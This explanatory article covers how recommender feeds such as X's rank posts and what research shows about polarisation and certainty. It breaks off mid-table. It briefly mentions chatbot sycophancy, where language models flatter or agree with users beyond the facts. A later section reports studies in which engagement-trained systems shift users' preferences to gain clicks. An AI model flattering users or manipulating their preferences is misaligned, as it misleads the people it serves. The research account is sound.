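# How recommender systems and persuasive technology affect polarisation and confidence

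## Polarisation, confidence and how a feed chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Such systems arrange the posts on Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), pick the next video on YouTube and TikTok, and fill the front pages of online shops. Scholars have argued for more than two decades about whether personalised media drive people's political views apart, make opponents dislike each other more, or leave people surer than their evidence warrants. Chatbots now raise similar questions, because language models tend to agree with, validate or flatter their users beyond what the facts support, which researchers call sycophancy.

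Part of the disagreement is about what "polarisation" means. One experimenter measures whether voters' opinions on immigration changed, another how warmly those voters feel towards the other party, and a third how certain they are, and all three may call their subject polarisation. A feed could change any one of these without changing the others, so it helps to know exactly what a feed does and what each researcher measured.

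### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

There are far more posts than a person could read, and a phone shows one or two at a time, so the software behind a feed narrows them down in stages. X's "For You" feed, which users see by default when they open the app, is a convenient example because X has published much of its code.

The system first gathers candidates, which, according to the documentation that X (2026) released with the code, are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers from across the network. To find the strangers' posts, the software uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to turn each post into a list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and retrieves the posts with the largest totals. Suppose the lists had only two entries, one for politics and one for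 cooking. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and a political post at (0.8, 0.0) give 0.72. The same user and a recipe at (0.1, 0.9) give 0.18, so the political post is more likely to be retrieved. Real lists are much longer (even the small demonstration model that X released uses 256 entries), and their entries, which are learned in training, have no such labels. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this "two-tower" design as today's standard. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

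A second model then estimates the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions on each remaining post. X's documentation of May 2026 lists fifteen actions. Most are welcome to the platform, such as liking, replying, reposting, sharing, lingering over the post or following its author. Four are unwelcome: marking the post as uninteresting, muting, blocking and reporting. The model bases its estimates on the user's past engagement, and X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system. This means that no engineer has written a rule giving angry or political posts more weight. If the model favours such posts for some user, it learned to do so from people's past behaviour.

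The software then combines the predictions into one number:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of an action, and wᵢ is a weight the company sets, positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) calls such a formula a value model and reports that most platforms mainly use a weighted sum of this kind. Engagement ranking orders items by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time.

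X also released its weights in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Business Insider's reading of them: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Four of these weights can be used to rank three invented posts, with invented probabilities for a single user.

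| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | P(copy link) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the rival party | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.66 |
| Notice of new bus times | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.52 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.28 |

For the attack on the rival party, the sum is 0.5 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.004 = 0.66, and most of it comes from the one-in-ten chance of a reply. The user is nearly four times as likely to like the holiday photo, yet the photo comes last. Ranking by likes alone would exactly reverse the order. By choosing the weights, the company therefore chooses what kind of post ranks higher, even when nobody there has an opinion about the posts themselves.

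Negative weights can reorder the list again. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an anonymous walkthrough whose writer read the code with the help of AI, puts the weight for a report at minus 234. If this user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the attack on the rival party, the post's score drops by 0.234 to about 0.43, below the bus times. Each weight multiplies a predicted probability for one viewer, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Some people have therefore been wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes, and Hutchinson's article similarly misleads when it uses the phrase points "per action". According to JOPR, the weights also allow for how common each action is, since a rare action needs a large weight for its small probability to affect the total.

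In the last stage, X sorts posts by score after some adjustments. It lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen, and runs a final check for spam and violent material. According to JOPR, the system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. An author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and a post by a stranger keeps 75 per cent. These percentages do not measure changes in audience, because a score matters only through its effect on the order of posts. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the gain in reach could be smaller or larger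 than that, depending on the user and the post.

Companies also change their formulas often. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two changes at X that move the feed away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies, so the August weights describe the feed only as it was then. Other platforms have different aims. Tech Policy Press' *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* distinguishes feeds that optimise for active engagement, such as commenting and sharing, from those that optimise for passive watching and browsing. A finding about one company's feed in one year may therefore not apply to another company's feed, or to the same feed later.

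Whatever the user likes, skips or replies to in the feed becomes data for the next round of predictions, which creates a feedback loop. De Pasquale and colleagues list several ways these data mislead. People can respond only to posts they have seen, so the absence of a click may mean that a post bored someone or that it never appeared. Items at the top also get more attention than their relevance warrants. The data therefore reflect both the user's tastes and the system's earlier choices. Some theorists have built mathematical models in which this loop gradually hardens opinions.

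Published code cannot show whether that happens to real people. As Narayanan noted, Twitter withheld its trained models and the data behind them in 2023 for privacy reasons. Even complete code would not show how users react to the feed or how the feed then adapts to them.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and persuasive technology

The fear that personalisation would divide the public is older than these systems. In *Republic.com* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about the "Daily Me", a newspaper tailored by each reader. He drew on a finding from social psychology that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. He popularised the term "echo chamber" for settings where people mostly hear their own views repeated. In his account, much of the division comes from readers' own choices about what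 to read and whom to talk to.

Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, shifted attention to software in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content that personalisation produces. He wrote that links posted by conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on those from liberal friends. When he asked two friends to search Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, one got news of the spill and the other got information for investors. Pariser stressed that people don't choose to enter a filter bubble and don't see what it leaves out.

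Echo chambers and filter bubbles can exist without each other. Someone who follows only members of one party and reads their posts in order of time is in an echo chamber, even though no personalised ranking is involved. Someone whose personalised video feed shows only bicycle repair is in a filter bubble that contains no political views. De Pasquale and colleagues define an echo chamber as an environment where a user meets *only* beliefs that match their own. Few people are in that position, but many may meet *mostly* agreement, so researchers who use stricter or looser definitions can look at the same browsing records and disagree about whether echo chambers are common.

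Persuasive technology has a separate origin. The Stanford psychologist B. J. Fogg began to study computers as instruments of persuasion in the 1990s. In *Persuasive Technology* (2003), he defined the term as any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviours without coercion or deception. A chatbot that a campaign has instructed to win votes for its candidate clearly fits this definition. An engagement-ranked feed fits it with respect to behaviour, since its makers want people to keep reading and replying. If the feed also changes somebody's opinion of income tax, that is an unintended side effect, which the definition does not cover. Most research on feeds studies side effects of this sort.

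### What can change in a person's opinions

Suppose researchers ask two groups how much they agree with lowering taxes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone in the left-leaning group answers 40 and everyone in the right-leaning group answers 60. Everyone also rates their certainty as 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then change the groups' feeds for a few months and ask again. The table shows some possible results.

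| Result | Left group | Right group | Gap | Average distance from 50 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Shift to the right | 45 | 65 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Attitude polarisation | 35 | 65 | 30 | 15 | 4 |
| Convergence | 45 | 55 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Greater certainty | 40 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 6 |

A shift moves opinion in one direction. If two groups both move five points to the right, the gap between them stays the same, so a shift can decide an election without polarising anybody.

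Attitude polarisation is a widening gap between the opinions of people who began on different sides. Researchers measure it by comparing that gap before and after, or between people with different feeds. In the example, the overall average stays at 50 while the groups move apart. Testing only the average would miss the polarisation, and testing only the gap would miss the shift to the right. The opposite of polarisation is convergence, a narrowing gap.

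Attitude extremity is the distance between one person's answer and the midpoint of the scale, here 50. It often rises with polarisation, as in the table, but not always. If half of the left group moved from 40 to 20 and the other half from 40 to 60, the group's average would stay at 40 and the gap between the camps would not change. But the group's average distance from the midpoint would double, from 10 to 20. An experiment that finds more extreme individuals therefore does not show that the two camps have moved apart.

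Affective polarisation concerns feelings towards people and is not necessarily connected with policy. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is the rating for one's own party minus the rating for the other, so a respondent who gives 75 to their own party and 25 to the other scores 50. If those ratings later fall to 65 and 15, the score is still 50, even though the respondent feels colder towards both parties. A falling score may mean more warmth for opponents or less for allies, which are very different outcomes. Some researchers also ask about social distance. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) combined thermometer ratings with a question about how comfortable people would be as friends with supporters of the other party.

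Attitude certainty is how sure a person is of an opinion. Researchers usually measure it with a direct question, such as "How certain are you of your view on this issue?", answered on a numbered scale. Certainty is separate from extremity, because a person can be entirely sure of a moderate view or unsure of a radical one. In the last row of the table, nobody's opinion has moved, but people who are surer may be harder to persuade later, so an experimenter who doesn't measure certainty could miss a real effect.

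Measuring overconfidence also requires a standard to check the confidence against. In one form of overconfidence, people's confidence exceeds their accuracy. Researchers give people factual statements and ask whether each is true and how likely their answer is to be right. Somebody who reports 90 per cent confidence on average but gets 70 per cent of the answers right is overconfident by 20 points. In the other form, people rate themselves higher than their actual standing in a group. Researchers ask them to estimate how their score compares with those of others, then check their actual rank. If participants claim on average to have beaten 65 per cent of the group, the group as a whole is overrating itself, because the average rank has to fall in the middle.

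A value question, such as whether a country ought to admit more refugees, has no correct answer to check against, so when a person's certainty about it rises from 60 to 95, there is no accuracy score to subtract. One could argue that hearing an old argument for the tenth time should not make anyone surer, but a survey scale cannot justify that claim about how repetition ought to affect belief. It needs a separate defence. Researchers can, however, check the factual claims that people bring to the question, such as how many refugees arrived last year.

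Even on factual questions, certainty and overconfidence can change independently. If a search engine raises people's confidence from 60 to 80 per cent and their accuracy by the same amount, they become more certain but no more overconfident. If a misleading feed lowers their accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent while their confidence stays at 80, their overconfidence grows by 20 points with no change in certainty.

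### How to read the experiments

People who spend hours on a political feed differ from people who do not, and probably did before they opened it. A survey that finds more hostility among heavy users therefore cannot show whether the hostility or the heavy use came first. Random assignment deals with this by leaving to chance who gets which feed. The groups are then similar on average in age, politics, temper and everything else, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the feed. Stray and colleagues, for instance, had volunteers install a browser extension that could rearrange Facebook, Reddit and X on a desktop computer, and randomly assigned 9,386 of them to either the platforms' ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. The comparison holds only if similar people drop out of each group. The researchers checked for differences in who dropped out and found none.

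Preregistration means that researchers record which outcomes they will measure, and how they will analyse them, before they see the results. Without it, they could measure many outcomes and report only those that changed. A result usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If researchers test ten unrelated outcomes and there is no true effect on any of them, the chance that at least one passes the test is about 40 per cent. Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes in advance, along with the decision to pool all five alternative rankings. Readers can therefore see that three of the ten changed, whereas less careful researchers might have reported only those three.

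Studies often report results in standard deviations (SD) because their scales differ. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If thermometer gaps have a standard deviation of 30 degrees, an effect of 0.1 SD is 3 degrees. If an outcome follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.1 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and an increase of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th.

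The same experiment can sound trivial or substantial depending on the unit. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings lowered the combined index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, which amounts to about one percentile for a person in the middle. On the thermometer alone the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. They compare this with the long-run rise of affective polarisation in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year, and arrive at two and a half years' worth. Both descriptions are accurate. (The first figure refers to the index and the second to the thermometer, so one cannot divide them to recover the standard deviation.)

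A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the effect is zero. If an experiment estimates an effect of 0.01 SD, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.05, it has ruled out a large effect in either direction, but the true effect could still be as big as the one Stray and colleagues found.

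## The view that recommenders polarise by reinforcing existing preferences

The oldest argument against personalised feeds is that a recommender system learns which way a user leans and then shows them more content that fits, which strengthens the leaning. The stronger leaning changes what the user clicks next, and the cycle repeats. If all of this is true, two people who begin slightly apart can end up far apart, even if nobody at the company intended it.

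Recommender systems are built to learn what users like, and few people dispute that they do. People disagree about whether the systems show users a more one-sided mix of content than they would choose for themselves, and whether seeing that mix changes their views.

### A model with one user and two kinds of content

A small model makes the argument precise. Suppose a platform carries two types of content, A and B, and a user's taste for A is a number x between 0 and 1. At 1 the user wants only A, at 0 only B, and at 0.5 the user has no preference. The feed shows A with probability

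p = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

and in each period, which is long enough for the user to see many items, the user's taste moves a fifth of the way towards what the feed showed:

new x = x + (p − x) / 5

A user whose taste for A starts at 0.60 gets a feed in which the share of A is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.692. The user's taste moves a fifth of the way toward that share, to 0.618. The feed then shows slightly more A, and the next step is larger, taking the user's taste to 0.640. After ten periods it is 0.86, and it keeps approaching 1. A user who starts at 0.40 moves toward 0 by the same amounts, so the gap between the two users grows from 0.20 to 0.72 in ten periods.

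In this model, tastes drift only if the feed exaggerates them. If p = x, a user with a taste of 0.60 sees 60 per cent A, so p − x is zero and the taste stays where it is. That feed is still personalised, because a user at 0.40 sees 40 per cent A, but personalisation alone does not change anybody's taste. The more the feed exaggerates, the faster tastes move. De Pasquale and colleagues work through a similar example in which the feed shows only the side the user already favours. With a step of one fifth, that feed would move a user from 0.60 to 0.68 and then to 0.744.

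The model also assumes that a user's original taste has no lasting influence. Suppose instead that things such as upbringing, friends or a job pull the user a tenth of the way back to the original taste of 0.60 after each step. The taste still rises, but it stops at about 0.83. If they pull the user halfway back, it stops at 0.62.

| Periods | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed exaggerates, no anchor | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
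| Feed mirrors taste (p = x) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Feed exaggerates, pull of one tenth | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Feed exaggerates, pull of one half | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The same feed can therefore produce a near-fanatic or almost no change, depending on how strongly the user's original reasons pull back.

A common proposal is to mix in some random content. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate this and find that it keeps opinions away from the extremes. But the arithmetic of their example suggests that a small amount has only a limited effect. If one item in five is drawn at random from a scale of 0 to 1 and the rest sit at the user's favoured extreme of 1, the average item is at 0.9, and a user who stays on that side of the middle will end up near that value.

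### Where the drift comes from

The strongest general result comes from Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's interest in an item as a number with no upper or lower limit, and call it degenerate if it eventually strays arbitrarily far from its starting value. They proved that this happens to any item shown infinitely many times, provided that each showing has a chance of raising interest when it is above some level, and a chance of lowering it when it is below that level. These conditions are so mild that an interest that went up or down by the toss of a coin would meet them, so this theorem covers random wandering as well as reinforcement. They also proved that, under stricter conditions, the interest runs off to one extreme and stays there. The average push away from the middle must always exceed some fixed amount,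 and single steps must be limited in size.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user choosing among 100 items, shown five at a time for 5,000 rounds. Under every system that tried to pick popular items, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Interests also drifted when the system picked items at random, but much more slowly. In this framework, the user's psychology determines whether interests drift, and the recommender can only speed up or slow down the drift. The most effective way to slow it was to keep adding new items, because the system then didn't have to show any single item forever.

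The paper's appendix describes users who don't drift. Suppose each showing of a subject multiplies a user's interest in it by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 becomes 1.1, then 1.21, and passes 10 after 25 showings. If k is −0.1, as it might be for someone who tires of the subject, the interest shrinks towards zero and no recommender can make it grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that we typically do not know which dynamics real users follow.

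Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) objected in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that this approach treats every item as unrelated to every other, whereas real systems infer from one liked video that the user will like similar ones. Their model matches users with items much as X's retrieval stage does. They proved that preferences in this model stay constant only if the user has none, and that any initial preference, however faint, grows with every round. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, the predicted chance of liking an item moved towards 1 for items the user was inclined to like and towards 0 for the rest.

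The proof depends on the assumption that people have what Facebook (2021), in its summary of the work, called "a slight inclination to reinforce their opinion". In the equations, the user always likes a favoured item slightly more than the system predicted, and a disfavoured one slightly less. The system corrects its estimate, and the user's preference then moves slightly beyond the new estimate. If the inclination is set to zero, which is the p = x case, the predictions are right on average, so the system has nothing to correct and the growth stops.

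Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook. They found users for whom, averaged over a week, more than a quarter of recommended videos probably contained borderline nudity. They split these users into two groups of about 37,000 and, for one group, cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. Over three weeks the treated users saw progressively less of this material than the others, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent overall. This suggests that the feed had been giving them more of it than they wanted. The experiment doesn't show that the earlier videos had changed their tastes, because the researchers measured only what people saw and did, not what they preferred.

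Opinions differ from tastes in videos, partly because people argue with what they read. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) started from a standard model in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their friends. They proved that this averaging can never increase disagreement between connected people, even if almost everyone's friends are like-minded. In this model, an echo chamber keeps its members' opinions similar but does not make them more extreme.

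To get polarisation, Dandekar and colleagues added biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's view and find fault with evidence that does not. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people on opposite sides of an issue the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides reported more extreme views afterwards. The model represents the strength of this bias by a number b, which is 0 for someone who weighs all evidence alike. Suppose a person whose opinion is 0.60 sees a balanced set of sources and gives them as much weight as their own opinion. Their opinion moves to 0.55 if b is 0, stays at 0.60 if b is 1, and moves to 0.62 if b is 2. A balanced feed would therefore also polarise sufficiently biased readers, and adding variety would not help.

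They use recommenders to show where the formula in the worked model could come from. They imagine readers who own red and blue books, and an algorithm that picks one of a reader's books at random and recommends the most similar one. Someone whose shelf is 60 per cent red gets a red recommendation 60 per cent of the time, so the recommendations match the reader's taste exactly. If the reader accepts every recommendation, the proportions stay the same. But a biased reader accepts red books with probability 0.6 and blue ones with probability 0.4, so the share of red among the accepted books is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), the 0.692 from before. The reader's bias causes all of this exaggeration. A different algorithm, which always recommends the single most relevant book, polarises even readers who have no bias. Someone who saw only the resulting bookshelves could not tell which process had produced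 them, which is one reason researchers have found it so hard to divide responsibility between users and software.

### Recent models and an experiment on clicks

Several newer models keep the feedback loop and add more realistic users. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates 500 users who watch, like or dislike short videos. A pull with a strength of one tenth draws each user back towards their initial opinion. When most users started near the middle, a system that strongly favoured each user's past choices increased the spread of opinion by about a third. When the population was already divided into two camps, the same system brought people slightly closer together. In some runs, one mildly worded video went viral and reached everyone, and opinions gathered around its position. Whether the recommender polarises users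 therefore varies within the model, and the results suggest that recommenders might do more harm in a moderate society than in a divided one.

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates users who ignore posts too far from their own views and can unfollow people they disagree with. If the system recommends posts close to a user's opinion, users first sort themselves into like-minded neighbourhoods, and the opinions of those neighbourhoods separate only later. Polarisation comes later than under a system that suggests friends of friends, but it ends up stronger. If real platforms behave like this, a short study could find echo chambers but end before polarisation appeared.

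In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Nasim Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) simulated users with language models instead of equations. The models read posts and reported a new position on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding recommendations raised the average distance from the midpoint, and the variance of opinions, by up to 0.12. With this method, researchers don't have to write a rule for how people respond to arguments, but the rule the language model follows is hidden. The result is evidence about people only to the extent that the model's reported positions change in the way people's opinions do.

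*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,534 Americans. Participants picked an article from lists of ten about the same event, on topics such as vaccination and immigration, and said whether they would like or share it. Each choice moved articles up or down the list for the next participant. In one condition, everybody contributed to a common list and only clicks counted. In the other, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants had separate lists, and a click followed by a like or share counted 101 times as much as a click alone.

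The separate lists soon looked very different from the common one. In the common list, centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 and extreme-right ones 7.7. In the list for right-leaning participants, centrist articles fell to 5.5 and extreme-right ones rose to 3.2. Clicks on extreme articles from a participant's own side went up by about 20 per cent on both left and right, while centrists' choices did not change significantly. These changes arose partly because participants with extreme views were more likely to react to articles. In an earlier round of the study, nearly half of them said they would "like" or share what they had read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of the others. Their reactions pushed extreme articles up the list, where more moderate people on the same side then saw and clicked them.

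This is good evidence that engagement ranking combined with personalisation can show people more of the same kind of content, and more extreme versions of it, and that people will click on it. But each participant saw only one list per topic. Although the lists drifted, D'Ignazi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinions shifted with them.

Shopping data suggest that clicks may overstate such changes. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, a 2020 analysis of logs from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, found signs that users' interests reinforced themselves in what they clicked, but less so in what they bought. Clicking takes little effort, so a person may browse more of something without wanting it much more.

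### Whether a platform gains by changing its users

The drift described so far is a side effect of predicting what people like. A further argument is that training a system for long-run engagement rewards it for changing what people like. Suppose a reader clicks on 50 per cent of the sober news reports they see and 40 per cent of the sensational ones, but after seeing three sensational reports acquires the habit and clicks on 80 per cent of them. A system that maximises the chance of the next click always picks the sober report, which gives an expected five clicks from ten recommendations. A system that maximises total clicks over all ten picks sensational reports from the start, which gives an expected 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8. The second system changes the reader's habits because this produces more clicks, even though nobody programmed it to manipulate anyone.

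Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system can also improve the accuracy of its predictions either by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. They distinguished between whether an incentive exists and whether a particular training method leads a system to respond to it. To test this, they gave learning programs two numbers to predict. The best guess for both was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one would make the other easier to predict later. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. When the researchers trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, the programs often did, because the selection rewarded results over a longer period.

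In a simulated news service, the second method also caused earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, so it is not evidence that real ones do, but it shows that changing the training procedure can bring out such behaviour without changing the official goal. A company that tries several versions of its feed for months and keeps the one that retains the most users is making a somewhat similar selection, even if each version is optimised only for the next click.

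A system can also make its audience more predictable by driving some people away. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and puts off moderates. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate a platform with two groups of almost equal size, in which one group gets suitable recommendations 50 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Users who get no suitable recommendations leave, and newcomers resemble those who remain, so the second group shrinks to a small minority. The users of such a platform could become more extreme on average without anyone changing their mind.

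In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the harm to users. They trained a system on simulated users to maximise engagement over time, then scored its recommendations against three sets of preferences: those users had at each moment under its influence, those they had started with, and those they would have had under random recommendations. They also trained a version that was penalised for moving users' preferences too far from the second and third sets.

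| Preferences used as the standard | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the system had produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the users appeared very satisfied, but only when judged by preferences that the system itself had produced. The recommendations had slightly negative value under the users' original preferences, a difference that an engagement figure alone would not show.

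How far this applies to current feeds is uncertain. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, systems that plan ahead in this way remain largely experimental, and X's published formula scores a post by the user's likely reactions to that post. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to change people, but it can still do so. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the work by Carroll and colleagues, noted that such systems can shift preferences in undesirable ways. The feed in the worked model looks only one step ahead, and it moves its user almost to 1.

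### What researchers found on YouTube

Researchers tested these ideas mainly on YouTube, because critics in the late 2010s described its recommendations as a "rabbit hole" that led from ordinary videos to extremist ones. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and over 70 million comments. They found that many people who commented on white-nationalist "alt-right" videos had earlier commented only on milder channels that shared some of the same themes. The researchers could also reach some of the more radical channels from the milder ones by following YouTube's recommendations.

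This fitted the theory, but comments show only the order in which people arrived at channels, not what led them there. The recommendations the researchers collected were also not personalised. In 2019 YouTube changed its system to recommend less borderline material, so the study is mainly evidence about an older version of the site.

To test personalisation, Muhammad Haroon and colleagues created 100,000 automated accounts for an audit published in 2023, gave them viewing histories with different political leanings, and let them follow the recommendations. The accounts received videos that matched their leaning, and for right-leaning accounts the match became closer as they followed more recommendations. This supports the premises that the system learns a user's leaning and shows more of the same. But the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme along the way. Recommendations from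 channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, became more frequent but never exceeded 2.5 per cent of the total, though more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one.

People choose what to watch, unlike automated accounts that click on whatever comes next. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020. A small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels and of the "alternative" channels that often lead to them. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos and rarely followed them. This weakens the claim that the system leads unsuspecting viewers to extremism, but it doesn't show whether the videos made resentful people more resentful.

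Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West offered an explanation for why audits and viewing records disagree in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, blindly following recommendations leads to extreme niche content, as the audits found. But few people follow recommendations this way. Most users get little out of such content and pass over it when they have a choice, and the system learns from this to recommend it less.

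Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) built "counterfactual bots" to separate the system's contribution from the viewer's. Some bots copied a real person's entire viewing history. Others copied it up to a certain point and then followed only the recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched *less* partisan content than the real people had gone on to watch, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisans. In terms of the worked model, p was below x, so the feed would have pulled these viewers back towards the middle. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the home page adjusted more slowly. The recommendations clearly adapted to viewers' preferences, but did not lock viewers into those preferences or exaggerate them. This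 is the most direct evidence against the premise that recommenders show people more of the same than they would choose, at least for partisan videos on YouTube after 2019.

Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) measured whether recommended videos change opinions, which none of these studies did. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site built to look like YouTube, using real YouTube videos on political issues such as gun control. They altered YouTube's recommendations so that some people got a balanced choice and others a slanted one. In some versions the videos also became steadily more extreme. The slanted recommendations affected what people watched, but the researchers found no consistent effect on their policy attitudes. They concluded that the burden of proof now lies with those who claim that algorithms polarise.

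The worked model helps to show what experiments as short as these can rule out. A user at 0.60 whose taste moves a fifth of the way to the feed would end one session 0.038 higher with the exaggerating feed than with a balanced one. If people's tastes have a standard deviation of 0.25, that is about 0.15 SD, which an experiment with 700 people in each group would probably detect. If the taste moved only a fiftieth of the way, the difference after one session would be about 0.015 SD, and an experiment would need more than 60,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. But after roughly a hundred sessions, that user would also be near 0.86 unless something pulled them back. Liu and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against fast reinforcement but much weaker evidence against slow reinforcement. However, an experiment on Facebook that reduced like-minded content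 for three months also found no measurable change in attitudes.

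## The view that feeds polarise by amplifying conflict

According to the conflict-amplification view, users of X and Facebook often encounter their political opponents, usually at their most hostile. Engagement ranking favours provocative posts because people react to them. The filter-bubble account, by contrast, is that people drift apart because their feeds rarely show them the other side. If the conflict-amplification view is right, feeds divide people by giving them an ugly picture of their opponents, and adding more opposing views could make polarisation worse.

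This view mainly predicts affective polarisation, so Liu and colleagues' finding that slanted videos did not shift policy attitudes is little evidence for or against it.

### How an angry reply brings more of what provoked it

X's formula gives a reply the same weight whether the user writes "congratulations" or "you should be ashamed". Suppose the system has to rank a friend's post about a local fair and a taunt from a politician of the rival party. The example below uses the weights from August 2026, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, with invented probabilities.

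| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's post | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Taunt, at first | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Taunt, after several angry replies | 0 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

At first the friend's post ranks higher. Then the user angrily answers a few taunts, and the system raises its estimate of the chance of another reply. Taunts now score twice as high as the friend's post, so the user sees more of them and has more chances to reply, which keeps the estimate high. This loop is like the one behind the filter bubble, except that disagreement drives it. It would weaken if the user ignored the taunts, or muted or blocked their authors. A user who likes allies' posts and argues with opponents would see more of both, and fewer posts that provoke neither reaction.

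*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) reported that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that references to opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. But this correlation can arise even if the ranking does not contribute, because people may choose to follow accounts that attack the other side.

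### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for the same people to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' choices of whom to follow. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, whose browsers recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement-ranked feed would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. The table gives the differences between the feeds in standard deviations, with positive numbers where the engagement-ranked feed scored higher.

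| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | 0.24 |
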